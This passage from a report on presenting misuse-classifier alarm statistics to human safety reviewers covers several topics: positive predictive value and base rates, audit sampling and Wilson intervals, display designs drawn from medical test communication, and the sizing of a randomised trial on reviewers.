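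The results are still a reason to measure decisions as well as estimates. A reviewer could learn to distrust a classifier that flags too much, yet gradually come to see the kinds of exchanges it flags as dangerous. Misuse reviewers may be more exposed to this than the participants were, because every exchange they read comes with the same advice.

Showing people the classifier's record in counts might help them decide when to trust it. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, recommend this for rules that software has learned from data. The software would report that a rule matched 100 films and was correct for 80 of them, instead of giving the rule a "confidence" of 80%. The count has the same form as "90 of these 1,090 alarms were real". But Kliegr and colleagues base the advice on general psychology experiments and call for studies that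 test it on machine learning.

The choice of chart can affect decisions even when the probability stays the same. In *Let's Gamble*, Bancilhon, Liu and Ottley (2019) gave 300 people a series of choices between a lottery and a guaranteed payment, with real money at stake. Some saw the odds as text and others saw one of five kinds of chart. Icon arrays tended to produce economically sound choices, while triangles and circles with areas proportional to the odds made people more likely to gamble. In a companion experiment, people overestimated small probabilities with all five charts, and icon arrays produced the smallest errors.

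A reviewer who overestimates a PPV of 8% will be more willing to act on an alarm. This helps if reviewers tend to ignore alarms, but hurts if they already suspend too many accounts. The experiment shows that two displays of the same number can lead to different decisions, but it can't predict which way a particular misuse display would shift them, because the lotteries had no chances below 5% and none of the charts was a unit square.

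## How could a display for safety staff be built and tested?

A company could avoid most of the difficulty by having experts judge a random sample of its past alarms and telling reviewers how many were harmful. If 4 of 60 were harmful, the estimated PPV would be 6.7%, and reviewers would not have to work it out from a base rate. A more elaborate display is worth building only if it works better than giving reviewers that count.

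Designers of a display for misuse reviewers have to draw on work in medicine and official statistics, so each design choice is an inference until someone tests it in a trial.

### Checking a sample of alarms

Sixty alarms give only a rough estimate. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ alarms is harmful, the Wilson method, which Schulz and colleagues used for the success rates in their trial, gives a 95% interval of

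$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96. For 4 out of 60, the interval runs from about 3% to 16%. To get within about two percentage points of a PPV of 8%, experts would have to judge roughly 700 alarms.

There should be plenty of alarms. At the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported, about 120,000 exchanges would produce 60 alarms. The experts' time is the bigger constraint, especially if real alarms are very rare. If the PPV were 0.2%, a sample of 60 would contain no real alarms about 89% of the time, and the company could then conclude only that the PPV is probably below 5%.

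Experts might prefer to focus on the most suspicious alarms. The company can still estimate the share of all alarms that are harmful if it weights the results by the size of each group, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does for samples of AI outputs. Suppose 200 of the 1,090 alarms have high scores. Experts read 30 of those and find 12 harmful, then read 30 of the other 890 and find none. The unweighted share is 12 out of 60, or 20%. But 12 out of 30 is 40%, which suggests 80 harmful alarms among the 200 with high scores, so the weighted estimate is 80 out of 1,090, or about 7%.

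The experts will also disagree with each other. *Dear Algo* (2026) describes a check of search and recommendation results in which people gave 900 ratings to 300 items and agreed unanimously on only 118. The researchers deliberately included many borderline items, but misuse alarms may be borderline too.

When most alarms are false, even occasional mistakes by experts can inflate the PPV. If experts miss 10% of the 90 real alarms and wrongly call 5% of the 1,000 false ones harmful, they will count 81 + 50 = 131 harmful alarms and report a PPV of 12% instead of 8%. A second opinion on those 131 would catch many of the 50 mistakes without anyone rereading the other 959.

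### When a measured PPV isn't enough

A measured PPV is reliable only while the traffic, the classifier and the definition of harm stay the same. When Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, any PPV it had measured in July became unreliable.

It is also the wrong number for choosing a threshold. Here are two invented settings for a classifier that receives 100 harmful requests in a million:

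| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 70 | 95 |
| False alarms | 200 | 5,000 |
| PPV | 26% | 1.9% |
| Harmful requests missed | 30 | 5 |

Anyone who saw only the PPV would choose the strict threshold, even though it misses six times as many harmful requests. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) warns of the same problem with a language model that labelled job adverts as remote. The model was almost always right when it applied the label, so a check of only the labelled adverts would have looked excellent, but it couldn't have shown how many remote jobs the model had missed.

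A company launching a classifier has no alarms to check yet, only error rates from tests and a guess at the base rate. Medical reviewers have the same problem when they describe a new test. *Interpreting results and drawing conclusions* (Bossuyt, Davenport and colleagues, 2013), a chapter in the handbook of the medical review organisation Cochrane, suggests calculating the PPV for a range of plausible base rates. In practice, the choice of base rate can be fairly arbitrary. *Data sources and methods used to determine pretest probabilities* (Oerbekke, Jenniskens and colleagues, 2020) examined 148 Cochrane analyses that used a base rate, and in 31 of them the reviewers had simply agreed on a figure among themselves.

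A single percentage is harder to adjust for a new base rate than counts are, but only when misuse becomes more common. If misuse becomes ten times more common, a reviewer who multiplies a PPV of 8% by ten gets 80%, but the correct answer is about 47%, because only the true alarms increase tenfold. If misuse becomes ten times rarer, dividing by ten gives 0.8%, close to the correct 0.9%.

### What to put on the screen

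The closest published model is a diagram for medical tests in *Understanding test accuracy research* (Whiting and Davenport, 2018). From left to right, it splits 1,000 imaginary patients by true condition and test result, then shows what happens to each group. Whiting and Davenport recommend using a larger population when the condition is very rare. They developed the diagram through focus groups, interviews and a survey of 67 people, so there is good evidence that people like it but none that it improves their estimates.

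They also acknowledge that it shows only one base rate. Showing several would fix this but can confuse people. Mustafa, Wiercioch and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making about Healthcare Related Tests and Diagnostic Strategies*, found that three base rates in separate rows overwhelmed users. Users responded better to two columns, each with a short description of a typical patient. The same users unanimously rejected a table with only sensitivity and specificity.

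A display for reviewers could use the same two-column layout. This one uses the invented classifier, with counts per million requests:

| | General chat: users of all kinds | School product: mostly pupils' homework |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that reach you | 1,090 | 1,009 |
| Really harmful | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests missed, if the classifier does as well as in tests | 10 | 1 |
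| Assumed base rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Last audit | 1 December 2026: 4 of 60 were harmful, so probably 3% to 16% of alarms | None yet |

The display shows alarms first because reviewers work at that stage of the cascade. It shows missed requests next to false alarms so that people consider both kinds of mistake when they judge the classifier. *Knowledge translation of prediction rules* supports showing the base rate too, since people need to know how likely an event is before they can judge the trade-off between misses and false alarms.

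The number of missed requests is the hardest to fill in. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) recommends checking rejected items directly and concentrating on those most likely to be misses. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes a similar method for online comments, in which a classifier first sorts the comments into groups. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

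For misuse, this would help only partly. Suppose 8 of the 10 missed requests scored just below the threshold, along with 9,992 harmless ones. Experts who read half of this group would find about 4 misses and correctly estimate that it contains 8. But if they also read 5,000 of the remaining 988,910 unflagged requests and found no misuse, those 988,910 could still contain nearly 600 misses. The display should therefore make clear that its figure depends on the tests.

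One experiment favours printing the range, though companies may worry that one as wide as 3% to 16% will make reviewers distrust the figure. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people short texts containing an estimate. Average trust in the number was 4.52 without a range and 4.31 with a numerical range, a difference that could have been due to chance. It fell to 3.51 when the text said only that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The participants were members of the public reading about topics like unemployment, so safety reviewers may respond differently.

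Some readers struggle with confidence intervals, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *How to communicate uncertainty in statistics*, so the display should include a plain sentence with the numbers. The Government Statistical Service's *Communicating quality, uncertainty and change* (2018) advises putting critical warnings beside the figures they affect. For reviewers, the most important warning would be something like "The classifier has changed since this audit."

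The range also shows whether the audit was large enough for a particular decision. *GRADE guidance 37*, part of a system for rating medical evidence, recommends setting thresholds in advance and checking whether the range crosses them. Suppose suspending an account without further reading is worthwhile only if the PPV is above 5%. A range of 3% to 16% crosses that threshold, so the company needs a bigger sample.

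Whiting and Davenport suggest an interactive version in which users choose the base rate. That would suit engineers setting thresholds, but there is little reason yet to give it to every reviewer. Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024) reviewed the research on interactive and animated graphics for communicating probability and found insufficient evidence for them.

### Testing it on reviewers

The best model for a trial comes from medicine. In *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015) randomly gave 874 doctors one of four descriptions of a test for an invented disease. The patient had a 50% chance of having the disease before the test, and the correct estimate of that chance after a positive result was 86%.

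| What doctors saw | Correct probability | Would treat the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Text with sensitivity and specificity | 11.8% | 55.7% |
| Text and a nomogram (a chart read with a ruler) | 25.8% | 57.7% |
| Text and a natural-frequency tree | 35.3% | 64.3% |
| Text and a curve showing the answer for every base rate | 39.9% | 65.1% |

Of the doctors given the tree, 84% correctly said how many patients with a positive result had the disease. More than half of them must then have failed to give the right probability. A trial with reviewers should therefore ask for the count and the probability separately, to show which step reviewers get wrong.

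The displays changed decisions much less than they changed estimates. We also can't tell whether the extra treatment was an improvement, because the scenario had no right answer. Anyone running a trial on misuse alarms would need to state in advance how bad each kind of mistake is.

It could compare four groups:

| Group | What reviewers see |
|---|---|
| Percentages | Base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate |
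| Natural frequencies | A 2×2 table of counts, including the total number of alarms |
| Natural frequencies and unit square | The same table beside a unit square |
| Audited PPV | "4 of 60 recent alarms were harmful", with the range and date |

The second and third groups get the same table because Böcherer-Linder and Eichler found that a table beat a unit square. Adding the square to the table tests whether area helps further, whereas replacing the table with it would mostly repeat their comparison. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the square needs a magnified inset, so some problems could start at the second stage of the cascade instead.

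Each reviewer would first estimate the PPV, as either a percentage or a count. The audited group only has to read this answer off the screen, so questions that change the base rate would test that group more fairly. At least one of these questions should make misuse more common, because simple multiplication comes too close to the right answer when misuse becomes rarer.

Reviewers would then see 100 alarms, 8 of them real, and decide whether to dismiss each one, investigate it or suspend the account. Real alarms should be rare in the trial because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Including 50 would give more data on misses but underestimate how often reviewers miss real alarms at work. The alarms also need answers that experts agree on, but using only unanimous cases would make the task easier than the real job, so the researchers should include some disputed ones and analyse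 them separately.

The main outcomes would be the error in each estimate, measured as a ratio, and the share of real alarms that reviewers dismissed. The researchers should also record wrongful suspensions, time per alarm and confidence. British intelligence analysts report how likely something is separately from how good the evidence is, as the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* describes. Reviewers could do the same to distinguish a well-supported estimate of 8% from a guess.

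About nine days later, everyone would solve new problems stated in percentages, without any display. This would show whether they had learned to convert the numbers themselves. The numbers should be different from before so that people can't reuse remembered answers.

### How many people would it take?

For two groups with expected success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and an average of $\bar p$, the number of people needed in each group is

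$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The answer depends heavily on the size of the expected benefit:

| Comparison | People per group |
|---|---|
| 4% to 24%, the meta-analysis's estimates for percentages and natural frequencies | about 46 |
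| 4% to 16%, if natural frequencies help less | about 97 |
| 40% to 55%, if a unit square adds 15 points in a skilled team | about 173 |
| 55.7% to 65.1%, the largest change in doctors' decisions | about 424 |

The second row is a realistic possibility. In three online studies reported in *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences*, only 14% to 17% of people solved problems presented in natural frequencies.

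A trial with four groups of the size in the third row needs 692 people. If the researchers make three comparisons and use a stricter significance level to account for them, they need about 231 people per group, or 924 in total. Some people will also miss the retest. Pighin and colleagues lost 44 of 300 participants before the end, and at that rate each group needs to start with about 203 people to finish with 173.

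### If the team is small

Few safety teams are likely to have hundreds of reviewers. Asking each person more questions would reduce the number needed, but only to a limited extent, because someone who gets one problem right will probably get the next one right too. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.5, ten answers from one person carry about as much information as single answers from 1.8 people. Asking ten questions each would then reduce the required group size from 173 people to about 95. It would fall to about 17 only if each person's answers were independent.

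It would be better for everyone to use two displays, as in the trial by Schulz and colleagues. Suppose 20% of reviewers succeed only with the unit square and 5% succeed only with the other display. The trial would need about 85 people, compared with 346 if they were split into two groups. The two-display trial would need about 176 if success with one display were unrelated to success with the other.

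The first display may change how people use the second. A reviewer who has just used counts may start converting percentages into counts, which would make the percentage display look more effective than it is. Earlier experience with similar problems can also distort the comparison. In the trial by Schulz and colleagues, students who had met such problems before did especially well with natural frequencies but worse than newcomers when given odds.

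Randomising the order spreads ordinary practice evenly between the two displays, but it doesn't remove this kind of carry-over if seeing counts first affects how people read percentages more than the reverse. The researchers could check by comparing only the first display each person used, though that comparison has the same low power as a small trial with separate groups. Separate groups are safer for comparing percentages with natural frequencies, where carry-over is most likely, and 46 people in each group may be achievable. Having each person use both displays makes more sense for comparing the table with and without the unit square, because both versions contain the same counts.

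Testing a team before and after it gets a new display would cost the least but be the least informative design, because practice alone could explain any improvement. Pighin and colleagues found a 25-point gain from practice, which is larger than the 15 points a unit square might add. A company with a dozen reviewers would do better to pool its staff with other companies' teams, or to run the first trial on security analysts and content moderators, and meanwhile show its own reviewers an audited PPV.
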